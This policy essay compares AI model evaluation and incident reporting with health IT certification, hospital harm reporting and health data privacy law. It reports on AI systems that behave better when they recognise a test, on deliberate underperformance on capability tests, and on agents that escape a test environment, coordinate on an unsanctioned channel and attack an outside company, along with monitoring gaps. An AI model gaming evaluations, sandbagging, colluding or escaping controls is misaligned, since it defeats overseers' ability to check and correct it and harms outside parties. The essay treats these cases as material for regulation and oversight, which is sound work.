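For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to estimate how likely each was to be a test. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the test the higher estimate about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. Models were better at telling tests from real use when the transcript showed an agent carrying out a task than when it showed an ordinary chat.

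Asking a model whether something is a test may itself prompt the suspicion, so the experiment doesn't show how often models suspect a test without being asked. Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some evidence of how often this happens. In about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests, the model wrote that it might be in a test. It may have suspected this in other transcripts without writing it down.

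A model's ability to recognise a test makes the test less reliable only if the model then acts differently. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, studied this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information that the user needed, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the training also made the model mention more often that it might be in a test. When the researchers altered its written reasoning to make it more or less aware of being tested, greater awareness led to fewer covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear when the model thinks it is doing real work.

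Anthropic tried a different method on Sonnet 4.5. Its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that were linked to recognising tests, and in some cases the model then misbehaved moderately more. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and this had made testing before release less reliable.

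#### Where does the likeness end?

A person at eClinicalWorks would have had to type in those codes, but a model can learn to behave better in tests without anyone intending it, because training rewards good behaviour in situations that often look like tests. The difference matters legally because SB 53 excuses honest and reasonable mistakes, so a company could publish a misleading score without breaking the law. Its defence would be weaker if it had evidence that its model recognised the test and didn't disclose that evidence.

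The problem is also harder to find in an AI model. An inspector with the source code could have found the 16 drug codes in an afternoon. Nobody can read a model's weights this way, although experiments like Anthropic's give a partial view.

Choosing test questions at random defeats software that holds only certain answers, but it doesn't help with a model that detects the general style of a test, because new questions share that style. Testers can make their scenarios more realistic, for instance by basing them on records of real work. They can also report how often the model appeared to treat a scenario as a test, so that a regulator can judge how far to trust the result.

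An EHR vendor wanted its product to seem more capable than it was, but the worst case for an AI model is that it seems less capable than it is because it deliberately fails a test of dangerous skills. Researchers have shown that models can do this when instructed to, though it is much less clear how often they would do it unprompted.

Volkswagen's critics also had the advantage of being able to test the cars safely on the road. A regulator can learn from real use whether a model deletes files without permission, but nobody can safely check that way whether it would help build a weapon. For the most serious risks, officials will have to rely on artificial tests and on people they trust to run them well.

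### Would independent verifiers solve the problem?

The eClinicalWorks settlement included an early version of an independent verifier. For five years the company had to pay an outside organisation to assess its software quality control. That organisation reported in writing to the company and the health department's inspector general twice a year. eClinicalWorks could propose an organisation, but the inspector general had to approve it and would choose one itself if the company didn't find an acceptable one within 60 days.

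The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers would work in much the same way, except that each developer would choose its own. EHR vendors had a similar choice of certifiers. eClinicalWorks allegedly deceived Drummond Group, which certified its software, and there is no sign that Drummond was complicit. But a certifier that competes for vendors' business has little reason to become known for trying hardest to detect cheating.

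#### Independence

Under the bill, an applicant for a licence would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and report its funding sources. For the separate annual audit, the auditor and the developer could have no financial interest in each other, and payment could not depend on the findings.

These rules prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest but leave a commercial one. Only a few companies are large enough to need a verifier under the bill, so each verifier might have two or three clients, and losing one could ruin it. People who understand frontier models well enough to judge them have also often worked for a developer, or may hope to. Officials might find hardly anyone qualified unless they applied the independence test so loosely that it did little to ensure independence.

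The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. The department would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the verifier had approved a model whose safeguards proved inadequate, unless it had identified the problem, recommended a suitable fix and been ignored. To protect itself, a verifier might list every conceivable weakness, leaving officials to work out which ones matter. And if only two or three verifiers exist, the department will hesitate to close one down, just as ONC has to consider the hospitals that use an EHR before it withdraws the product's certification.

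#### Access

Verifiers could ask for unredacted records and for access to staff and systems. Any security rules a developer imposed would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored. The annual auditors would have less protection, because a developer could restrict their notes or forbid them to copy material. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to prove a point that the developer later disputes.

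Without such a law, outside evaluators get only the access a developer agrees to. METR, a non-profit evaluation group, tested GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. OpenAI let METR read the model's reasoning and answered questions about how it had trained the model, which was more than outside testers usually received. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public report. METR disclosed this condition, so readers could take it into account. A legal right of access still matters, because METR had to give up some independence to get the information it needed.

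#### Cost and delay

The fees would be small for companies of this size. If verification cost $10 million a year, it would equal about 0.3% of the AI spending of a developer that had just reached the bill's threshold of $10 billion over three years. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger constraint. Verifiers could subcontract specialised work, such as tests of biological knowledge, while remaining responsible for the result, but developers and government also need many of the same experts. *Trust but Verify*, the November report on putting SB 53 into practice, argues that California too will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

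The bill's verification requirement would also take a long time to start. The Commerce Department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier one year after the department licensed the first one able to take clients. Even if the department issued that licence the day the rules were due, the duty to hire would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. The first report could come six months later, when a developer might already have released several new models.

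#### What would a verifier measure?

The bill's standard for developers is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", defined as safety measures good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A laboratory test can't settle whether a developer meets this standard, because that requires a judgement about how much risk society should accept. Two careful verifiers could look at the same evidence and disagree because one expects greater medical benefits from AI.

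Each applicant would also propose its own benchmarks and methods for the department to approve. This avoids the weakness of the EHR scripts, which every vendor could study in advance, but it gives up their main strength, that every product took the same test. The department could get some of both benefits by requiring every verifier to run a small common set of tests, with questions that developers never see and officials replace regularly.

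Congress could also borrow from the eClinicalWorks settlement by letting the department approve or assign each developer's verifier. A verifier that reported bad results would then no longer risk losing its client. Developers would object that an outsider they didn't choose might leak their secrets, so the department would need to take responsibility for security.

The bill would require a verifier to describe in its report any important limit on what it was allowed to see or test. This less prominent rule might be among the bill's most useful. If a developer refused to let anyone examine its strongest internal model, officials would at least learn that the tests had not covered it, and could ask why.

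## Do mandatory incident reports capture the incidents that matter?

Developers run evaluations to find problems before they do harm. Incident reports are the main way regulators learn about problems the evaluations missed, but the process can fail at four points. The company may not detect the incident, staff may notice it without recognising that it is reportable, they may recognise that and still not report it, or nobody may investigate the report.

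The remedy for missing incident reports depends on why they are missing. A larger fine might persuade a company to send a report it was withholding, but it won't help when an employee doesn't realise there is anything to report. In US hospitals, the largest cause of missing reports has been staff not recognising harm as reportable.

### How much patient harm do hospitals record?

The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) measured this by starting from patients instead of reports. It randomly sampled 780 of the roughly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses and coders screened their records for signs of harm from medical care, and doctors reviewed the 420 flagged cases. They found 302 harm events, of which 128 had serious effects, such as prolonging a hospital stay or contributing to a death, and 174 caused temporary harm that needed treatment.

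For *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), HHS OIG asked hospitals whether their incident reporting systems contained specific cases of patient harm. The hospitals answered for 293 cases and had recorded 40 of them, or 14%. Administrators explained why staff had probably not reported the rest.

| What happened to the event | Out of 100 harm events |
|---|---|
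| Not detected in time, because symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5 |
| Staff did not see it as reportable, for other reasons | 57 |
| Staff usually report this kind of event but did not this time | 25 |
| Staff reported it, but the hospital did not investigate | 4 |
| Staff reported it and the hospital investigated | 10 |

All 34 hospitals that OIG interviewed told staff to report any harm to a patient, but none kept a list of which events to report. Staff reported only one of 17 events involving catheters, although catheters are a common cause of harm. Administrators thought that staff often overlooked an event because nobody had made an obvious mistake, or because the harm was a known side effect of the treatment.

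Severity made no detectable difference to whether staff reported an event. They reported two of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. Four patients bled to death after receiving blood-thinning drugs, and no incident system recorded any of those cases.

The 14% reporting rate probably overstates how much useful information was lost. A drug can cause bleeding even when a doctor prescribes it correctly, so many harm events have no lesson for the hospital. In OIG's later sample, from 2018, better care could have prevented 43% of the events. The hospitals also answered about two years after the events, when they may no longer have had every record. But the true share reported could also be lower than 14%, because doctors reading old records can't find harm that nobody wrote down.

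#### Did the states find out?

About half the states ran reporting systems for hospital harm in 2008. According to HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting* (2012), 60% of harm events nationally happened in those states, but only 12% of the national total met a state's reporting requirements. Most states required reports of only a few serious kinds of event, so hospitals had no legal duty to report much of the harm.

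Hospitals had to report 35 of the sampled events to a state but reported only three. Six of the 32 unreported events had contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals' internal systems contained only four of the 35 events, and the hospitals reported three of those four. OIG concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify events, not hiding known ones. Staff had often treated the patient for a problem such as bleeding or infection but did not think of it as an incident.

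#### What had changed ten years later?

HHS OIG repeated the study with 770 patients from October 2018 and published the results in July 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals responded to OIG about 266 harm events. They had captured 94 of them (35%) and missed 49%. OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%.

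Hospitals seem to have improved, though the new study also counted events they found through other kinds of surveillance. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time patient monitoring flagged 40%. These hospitals found much of the harm by searching for it, which is a good reason to expect an AI developer to learn more from monitoring than from its employees' memories.

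The main difficulty was still recognizing harm. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease.

Even when hospitals had captured a harm event, they often failed to make the outside reports that rules required. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required outside reports for 15 of the 94 captured events, but hospitals had reported only five. State rules covered eight events, and hospitals had told the states about one. The seven they had not reported to the states included two deaths and two cases of permanent harm.

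In the earlier study, hospitals had reported three of the four events that they knew about and were required to report to a state. These numbers are very small, and OIG counted "don't know" as a failure to report, five years after the events. Still, they suggest that an organisation can get better at detecting incidents without reporting more of them to the government.

Some hospitals had misunderstood the rules. One did not report an infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but OIG's reviewers found that it began more than three days after admission. Misunderstanding is a weaker excuse for nursing homes, because staff can hardly overlook a fall that causes a major injury and puts a resident in hospital. Nursing homes failed to report 43% of such falls among Medicare residents, according to a September 2025 study listed in HHS OIG's *Adverse Events*.

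In 2012 the HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) asked two federal agencies to publish a list of potentially reportable events, so that staff would know what to report. In 2025 it was still asking them to agree on definitions of harm. Both agencies accepted the recommendation, but OIG still lists it as unimplemented.

### The plan to make software vendors report

A hospital may see a software fault once, while the vendor may hear about it from many customers. For example, a doctor might mean to choose penicillin from a menu but click on penicillamine, a different drug on the next line. The hospital could treat this as one person's slip, but the vendor is better placed to see that the menu keeps causing it.

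The Institute of Medicine's 2011 report *Health IT and Patient Safety*, which criticised vendors' gag clauses, proposed that vendors be required to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions linked to their products. A federal body with the authority to act on the reports would use them for learning. It would not punish vendors for what they disclosed, but a vendor that failed to report would face a penalty. Reporting by doctors and other users would be voluntary and confidential, according to PSQH's *IOM Issues Report on Patient Safety and Health IT*.

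The committee also wanted an independent federal body to investigate deaths and other harm. *IOM calls for monitoring and probe of health IT hazards* (O'Reilly, 2011) reports that the committee wanted the Food and Drug Administration to regulate the software if a voluntary approach to safety failed.

The committee found fewer reported errors than it expected. It took this to mean that people often did not recognise harm from software, and usually did not report the harm they did recognise. Few reports could also mean little harm, but the committee pointed to ample evidence from other areas of medicine that staff never report most harmful events.

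The health department chose a gentler approach in ONC's *Health IT Patient Safety Action and Surveillance Plan*, which relied on powers the department already had. ONC said it would encourage vendors to share responsibility for safety and would work with them on a code of conduct. eHealth Initiative (2013) supported industry codes but urged ONC not to enforce them as regulations. ONC later paid for guides and reports to make voluntary reporting easier. Vendors whose products the FDA did not regulate could therefore still decide for themselves whether to report a dangerous fault.

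SB 53 goes further than this plan because it legally requires the company that makes the technology to report incidents. But most of its triggers require harm, while the committee's "unsafe conditions" would have included a confusing menu before it hurt anyone.

### Do more reports produce more learning?

Pennsylvania has collected reports of near misses for more than 20 years. Under a 2002 law, hospitals and some other facilities must report "serious events", which harm patients, and "incidents", which could have harmed them. Kram (2005) described Pennsylvania as the only state that required both.

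The state received 326,672 reports in 2025, or about 900 a day, according to *Patient Safety in Acute and Ambulatory Care in 2025* (Kepner and Jones, 2026). Of these, 96.0% were incidents, or 24 for every serious event.

One near miss in Pennsylvania eventually changed practice across the country. A patient's heart and breathing stopped, and clinicians nearly didn't try to revive him because he was wearing a yellow wristband, which in that hospital meant "do not resuscitate". The nurse who had put it on also worked at a nearby hospital, where yellow meant not to draw blood from that arm. *Use of Color-Coded Patient Wristbands Creates Unnecessary Risk* describes how another clinician noticed the mistake in time.

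The report didn't contain enough information to suggest a solution, so the Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that receives the reports, surveyed facilities about their wristbands. The 139 that answered used many different colours and meanings, according to *A Decade of Dedication to Improvement* (Clarke, 2013). Eleven facilities then worked out a common standard, which the American Hospital Association drew on for a national one. Nearly every state and the US military have since adopted the standard, according to the Authority's *Lessons from Event Reports*.

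The patient survived, so a rule that covered only deaths or injuries would have excluded this report. But the report was useful only because an analyst saw that the same confusion could happen elsewhere and because the agency could ask for more facts.

Pennsylvania had less success preventing wrong-site surgery, in which surgeons operate on the wrong part of the body. From 2007 the Authority published the number of cases every quarter, but the number did not fall for a long time. Analysts studied the reports, visited hospitals and identified 21 practices that help prevent the error. Cases fell only at facilities whose leaders committed to the changes or that joined a group working on them together, and rose at the other facilities.

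Clarke called it "speculative" to claim that reporting and the advice based on it directly improve patients' health. He was the Authority's clinical director and had edited its journal for ten years, so he had reason to judge its work favorably. He also noted that malpractice claims in the state fell from 701 in 2003 to 329 in 2010, but many other things could explain the drop.

The inspector general's two studies offer a little more evidence. In the first, hospitals changed a policy or practice after five of the 293 events (1.7%). In the second, they made improvements after at least 11 of 266 (4.1%). Capturing more events may have contributed to the higher rate. But the second study counted measures such as staff training, and the inspector general had enough information to trace what followed for only 48 of the 94 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of those 48.

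#### A flood with gaps in it

Pennsylvania's law required hospitals to report harm of any severity, but hospitals there reported only three of the 22 harm events in OIG's 2008 sample. A state can receive many reports and still miss most of the events that hospitals are required to report.

Underreporting matters less if the aim is to learn. Clarke wrote that the Authority tried to find each way a system fails rather than every instance of failure. One report about a wristband mistake was enough for that purpose, even if 50 similar mistakes went unreported.

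Differences in reporting matter much more if a regulator wants to know whether safety is improving. In 2025 the number of reports in Pennsylvania rose by 3.6%, while reports of the most harmful events fell by 5.8%. Kepner and Jones warn that such changes may come from differences in reporting. The same would be true of AI. If one developer reports 40 near misses and another reports four, the first may have worse models or better monitoring, and a regulator can't tell which from the counts alone.

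### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face began when OpenAI's agents got out of a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

California officials said the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. It is easy to see why for the three triggers that require harm.

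It is less clear whether the deception trigger applies. The agents used a channel that OpenAI had not approved, which could count as getting round its controls. But an agent can use an unapproved channel without deceiving its developer, and the trigger also requires that the behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. A company wanting to avoid reporting could find a defensible argument at each step, and if the attack had stayed secret, no official could have checked those arguments.

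*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. He thought the governor should have accepted the earlier SB 1047.

The FRONTIER Act would probably have covered the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked a company outside their test, because the attack seems to fit the bill's "loss of control" trigger, which doesn't require harm. OpenAI could reply that it never lost control because it could switch the agents off once it noticed them. The Commerce Department would need to say whether a developer has lost control when it can still switch its agents off but doesn't know that it should.

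In Europe, OpenAI told the AI Office about the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the Act made it reportable but that future incidents may escape the duty. An agent might escape its test environment but fail to get into anyone else's system, which would leave no breach to report. A developer could also rely on the Act's research exemption, or dispute the Commission's non-binding guidance on breaches.

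GovAI points out that even when the EU reporting duty applies, the rules don't require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learned with one another. The Commission can choose to investigate, but a company could detect, recognize and report an incident without anyone outside it finding out why it happened.

### When did it happen, and when did anyone know?

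An incident has at least three important dates: when it happened, when the developer detected it, and when the developer told someone else. These can be far apart. Anthropic detected the false tip to the Philadelphia police about two months after it was sent, and told the police only a week or two later.

Anthropic's October disclosure of the 20 mistaken visa applications doesn't by itself show whether the company noticed the mistake within a day or after several months. The regulator should ask about a developer's monitoring if it is slow to detect incidents, and about who held up the report if it detects them promptly but reports them late.

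Detection is a weak point at other companies too. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to watch its internal agents.

In both of Anthropic's cases, a government body received the model's message directly. The police had the tip from July, but they may have been unable to tell that a machine sent it. GovAI recommends more reliable "agent attribution", meaning ways to tell which AI agent took an action and who was running it. If the tip had carried a label that named Anthropic, the police could have called the company that day. A label would help with agents that make mistakes without trying to hide, but not with an agent that deliberately removed it.

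### Would near-miss reports overwhelm the regulator?

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. A rule limited to released products would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, the visa applications or the police tip, which all happened while companies were testing models.

A broad trigger might produce few enough near-miss reports for two people to read carefully, though the usual objection is that it would overwhelm officials with trivial reports. As a rough estimate based on Pennsylvania's ratio, if AI developers had five serious incidents a year and sent 24 near misses for each, the regulator would receive 120 near-miss reports, or ten a month.

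But AI could produce a much higher ratio of reports to incidents that matter. A developer may run thousands of agents through the same test, and each might try the same forbidden command. Many evaluations are also designed to provoke bad behaviour, so requiring developers to report every failed test would produce huge numbers of reports about tests that worked as intended.

A regulator could avoid most of this by requiring a report when an agent affects something outside the test environment or defeats a safeguard the test was not designed to challenge. It could also let developers group repeated events. If an agent tried the same trick 700 times, the developer would file one report with a count, but a new kind of failure would need its own report. This follows Clarke's advice to look for each way a system fails.

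A broad trigger also needs examples. Hospitals told staff to report all harm but received few reports, partly because staff didn't know what counted as harm. A short list for AI might include an agent that reaches a real outside system, uses a password nobody gave it, or switches off its monitor. Developers would still need a general category for unforeseen events, but engineers would not have to work out whether a switched-off monitor counts as a "near miss".

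Officials would have to avoid treating a high number of reported incidents as proof that a company is dangerous, because doing so would give developers a reason to look less carefully. The Institute of Medicine thought medical reporting systems could identify hazards but could not supply accurate counts. Legal protection for candid reports might also reduce the fear of reporting.

### Evidence, investigations and repairs

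GovAI also wants the law to specify what data developers must preserve. Without such a rule, hospitals still had the full incident report for only 19 of the 40 events they had captured in 2008 when OIG asked roughly two years later. For the other 21, they had archived little more than basic details such as the date and type of event.

Detection delays make log retention more urgent for AI. A developer that deleted its agents' logs after 30 days would have had little left to examine when it noticed in late September that a model had contacted the police in July. Developers have to keep logs for longer than incidents usually take to surface, and nobody yet knows how long that is. Complete logs from thousands of agents are expensive to store and may contain customers' information. A reasonable compromise would be to keep everything for perhaps a year, and to keep the records of any suspected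 incident until an investigation ends.

GovAI's most demanding proposal is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Hospitals in the 2025 study often decided not to investigate events because they thought the harm was expected or unpreventable, the same reasons they had failed to capture other events. An AI company that wrongly considers an event harmless will probably see no reason to investigate it, so an outsider should be able to overrule that judgement. GovAI notes that the limited, voluntary investigations of incidents such as the Hugging Face attack produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered.

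There is also a case for letting companies do much of the investigating themselves. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, once had two reporting systems. The internal one produced plans to prevent a repeat and tracked whether hospitals carried them out. NASA ran the other for staff who did not want to report internally, but it did not investigate causes thoroughly or follow up on fixes. The internal system received more than 1,000 reports for every one that NASA received, and the Institute of Medicine thought it had more potential to improve safety. An outside AI investigator would similarly need help from the engineers who built the system, and enough authority to see the logs if they refused.

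A regulator could run only a small number of investigations, because few people outside the developers could do them well. It could reserve them for cases where a model caused harm outside the company, escaped its controls for a long time, or repeated a failure that the developer had promised to fix. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. The visa applications might need only a detailed account from Anthropic and some questions from an official who understood it.

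GovAI's last recommendation is that developers should have to plan repairs, someone should check that the repairs were made, and other companies should be told what was learned. Pennsylvania's experience with wrong-site surgery strongly supports this. The Authority knew which practices prevented the error and published them, but wrong-site operations increased at hospitals where nobody took charge of the changes.

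## Who else may see the reports, and what may they be used for?

If AI companies share what they learn from incidents, more people will see their reports, including some who could use them against the company or a person named in them. Health law has long handled this risk through a bargain in which the government collects information without the patient's consent and, in return, accepts legal limits on who may see it and what they may do with it. But officials can change those limits after they have the data.

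### New York's prescription file

In 1972 New York created a central file of everyone who obtained the most dangerous prescription drugs, such as methadone and amphetamines. Doctors wrote each prescription for these drugs in triplicate. One copy, with the patient's name, address and age, went to the state health department, which recorded it on computer tape. The state wanted to catch people using stolen prescriptions, patients collecting drugs from several doctors, and doctors who overprescribed.

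A group of patients and doctors sued a few days before the law took effect. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Whalen v. Roe* (1977) describes the two privacy interests they relied on, which were keeping personal matters from becoming public and making important decisions independently. The second was at stake because a patient afraid of being labelled an addict might refuse a drug he needed. They had some evidence of this, as one child had come off his medication because of the file, one adult was getting his drugs in another state, and one doctor refused to prescribe such drugs.

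The state kept the paper forms in a vault for five years and then destroyed them. It kept the tapes in a locked cabinet, and no terminal outside the computer room could read them. Seventeen employees had access to the files, and 24 investigators could pursue cases the computer identified. Anyone who wilfully revealed a patient's identity without authority risked a year in prison and a $2,000 fine.

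The Court ruled unanimously for New York. It saw no evidence that officials would break the security rules, and an inquiry into similar files in California and Illinois had found no invasion of patients' privacy. Patients already had to reveal embarrassing facts to hospitals, insurers and health agencies. The Court accepted that the file had discouraged some use of the drugs, but pharmacies were still filling about 100,000 prescriptions for them a month.

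New York had used the computer data in only two investigations of patients in 20 months, but it did not have to prove that it needed the file. The Court said the legislature could abolish the file if it turned out to be "a mountain of useless information".

The justices left open what the Constitution requires if officials release such data without good reason, or if a state has weaker security. Justice Brennan, who joined the ruling, thought that spreading the data widely would need a compelling justification, and that computers might one day make it necessary to limit central files. Justice Stewart wrote separately to deny that the Constitution contains a general right to privacy. *Whalen* therefore gives states considerable freedom to collect health data, but offers little guidance on whether one agency may give the data to another for a new purpose.

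### What HIPAA allows

HIPAA, the main federal health privacy law, generally requires a hospital to get a patient's written permission before disclosing records for reasons unrelated to treatment, payment or running the hospital. One exception allows disclosure to public health authorities that have legal power to collect information to prevent or control disease, injury or disability. A laboratory can therefore send a patient's name and positive *Salmonella* result to the state without asking the patient.

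A hospital or laboratory must usually send only the minimum data the agency needs, though it may reasonably rely on what the agency says it needs. If another law requires the report, that law determines what goes in it. Patients can ask for a list of such disclosures from the previous six years.

HIPAA generally stops applying once the report reaches disease surveillance staff, because the law regulates health care providers, insurers and their contractors. State confidentiality laws then apply, and they vary. Federal agencies are subject to the Privacy Act of 1974, which lets an agency share a record without consent for a "routine use" compatible with the reason it collected the record. The agency must publish a notice describing the use, but few patients are likely to read it.

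### Medicaid data and immigration enforcement

In June 2025 the Associated Press (AP) reported that CMS had given the Department of Homeland Security personal data on Medicaid patients in California, Illinois, Washington state and Washington, D.C. All four places let some immigrants without legal status join health programmes paid for with local money. CMS staff had warned in writing that the transfer could break the law, but political appointees overruled them. A month later the AP reported a wider agreement that would give immigration officers access to data on all of the roughly 79 million enrollees.

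States have to send these data to CMS as part of running Medicaid, so this case is a good test of what can happen to compelled information. Since 2013, the immigration service had said publicly that it would not use information from health coverage applications to find people to deport.

Twenty states sued. In August 2025 a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, temporarily stopped immigration officers from using those states' data, mainly because the agencies had reversed a long-standing policy without a reasoned explanation. After the agencies published one, he allowed them on 29 December to resume sharing basic details such as addresses and immigration status, because a federal statute authorised it. He kept the block on other data, including medical information, because the agencies had not made clear what they would take or why.

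The promise to patients was weak because it rested largely on agency policy, which officials could replace once they had given their reasons. The judge's distinction between basic and medical data does little to protect someone hiding from deportation, since an address is the most dangerous information in the file. A legislature that wants to limit how officials use compelled data should write the limit into the statute and state that the limit overrides other laws giving agencies access to government records.

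### Do people avoid care as a result?

The states predicted that patients would leave Medicaid or stay away from doctors. That is plausible, but the effect of the data transfer alone would be hard to measure because immigration enforcement was increasing at the same time, and California closed its own programme to new adult enrollees without legal status in January 2026.

Older research offers better measurements of similar fears. When states began requiring reports of HIV infections by name, critics predicted that people would avoid testing. Nakashima and colleagues (JAMA, 1998) compared the number of tests at publicly funded sites in six states before and after the change. They found no significant drop beyond earlier trends. Testing could still have fallen among the people who most feared being on a government list without noticeably changing the total.

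New York's prescription file had a much larger effect when the state added benzodiazepines, a group of sedatives, in 1989. Wagner and colleagues (2007), in the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, found that benzodiazepine use among Medicaid patients fell by more than half. The rate of hip fractures did not drop, though doctors had hoped that fewer sedatives would mean fewer falls. Some patients probably lost a drug that was helping them. The study can't show how much of the change came from patients' privacy worries and how much from doctors who disliked the form or feared an investigation.

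Fear of immigration enforcement also reduces the use of health programmes. In *Inside the Refrigerator* (2014), the economist Tara Watson found that stricter enforcement lowered Medicaid enrolment among the children of non-citizens, even when the children themselves were citizens. This was an effect of enforcement in general, not of a data transfer.

People may also see a doctor but withhold information. In a national survey that Agaku and colleagues published in 2014, about 12% of adults said they had at some time kept information from a health care provider because they worried about data security. The survey relied on people's memories and didn't show whether the missing information mattered.

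Together, these studies suggest that people don't react much to a list held by a health agency, but react more when they or their doctors think someone will use it to punish them.

### A privilege for candid safety reports

Hospitals have a similar worry about lawsuits, so the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects some voluntary reports. A hospital can send accounts of errors and near misses to a patient safety organisation, a body that collects them from many providers and looks for patterns. Material the hospital prepares for this purpose is privileged, which means an injured patient's lawyer generally can't demand it or use it in court. The privilege has narrow exceptions, including one for evidence of a crime.

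The privilege does not cover the patient's medical record or a report that the hospital must send to the state, and a nurse can still testify about what she saw. The federal health department said in 2016 that hospitals could not use the privilege to avoid outside reporting duties.

Critics object that the rule hides facts from the people with the most reason to want them. A nurse may write a frank account in the hospital's incident system and only a few lines in the patient's chart. If that account is privileged, the patient may never learn that the same mistake had happened before.

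This was the dispute in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida*. The family of a woman who had suffered a severe neurological injury asked the hospital for its records of harmful incidents, which Florida's constitution entitles patients to see. The hospital handed over some records and claimed the federal privilege for others. In 2017 Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family, reasoning that the hospital could not make records privileged when state law required it to keep them. The next year, an Illinois appeals court upheld a hospital's claim of privilege. Staff writing a report therefore can't always know whether a court will protect it.

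It is unclear how much the Act improved reporting. HHS OIG found in 2019 that 59% of general acute care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that most of those hospitals valued doing so. But legal protection can only encourage staff to report mistakes they know about, and harm goes unreported mainly because staff don't recognise it.

### What might an AI report reveal?

An AI incident report can contain users' conversations, trade secrets, security-sensitive details and evidence against the developer. Each needs different treatment.

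**Users' conversations** are the closest equivalent to patient records. Suppose a developer reports that someone tried to get help growing a dangerous virus. The report might include the person's name and everything they typed, even though they might be a novelist researching a book. Before passing a report to another agency, California officials must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security, but SB 53 doesn't list users' privacy. After what happened with Medicaid data, that looks like a serious omission. Developers could remove names from the report and keep them separately, so that investigators would need a court order to get them.

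**Trade secrets** matter mostly when a law requires publication. In December 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, challenged a California law that requires companies to disclose information about their training data. It argued that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection is much weaker for confidential reports, which rivals can't read. But a government should be careful about promising confidentiality, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about pesticide data, that the government may owe a company compensation if it reveals trade secrets it had promised to protect.

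**Security-sensitive details** could help an attacker or another AI agent. A good report on an agent's escape from a test environment explains exactly how it got out, which other developers need to know quickly. The public can usually wait until those developers have fixed the flaw. Officials also have to protect the reports, since a foreign intelligence service would want a file of unfixed weaknesses at several AI companies. SB 53 tells Cal OES to restrict reports about internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but its reporting section doesn't do the same for other incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would apply the restriction to all incident reports.

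**Evidence against the developer** is the hardest to deal with. Hoefer points out that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which a plaintiff or prosecutor would want. The company has no strong moral claim to secrecy, because secrecy protects it from the consequences of its own conduct. The practical reason to offer some protection is that officials may get better reports.

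SB 53 gives reports very little protection. Its exemption from the public records law lets the state refuse a journalist's request for a report. But Cal OES can pass the report to other state agencies, and nothing in the exemption prevents someone suing the developer from demanding the developer's own copy. Developers also have to consider investigations by other states. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the July break-in, before California announced its own investigation.

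### Can a summary hide one of ten companies?

Cal OES's annual summaries, due from 2027, must be anonymised and aggregated, which would protect the AI companies involved. In health statistics, the same steps normally protect patients but often not hospitals, since CMS publishes many hospitals' infection rates under their names.

Anonymity is hard to achieve with so few companies. CMS usually does not publish counts of one to ten patients, because readers might work out who the patients are. If California received five AI incident reports a year, the same rule would blank out every figure in the summary.

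Suppose ten developers are subject to the law and Cal OES publishes details anyway. It reports in its summary that an agent escaped during an internal cybersecurity test in March and reached an outside company's server. Perhaps four of the ten run tests like that. If only one of the four announced a "pause for maintenance" that month, a journalist could make a good guess at which developer it was, and the company that owned the server might already know. A rival that had filed its own report could exclude it and know that the rest described other developers.

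Readers may also be able to combine summaries from different states. If one state gives the month of an incident and another gives its type, readers who see both learn more than either state intended to reveal.

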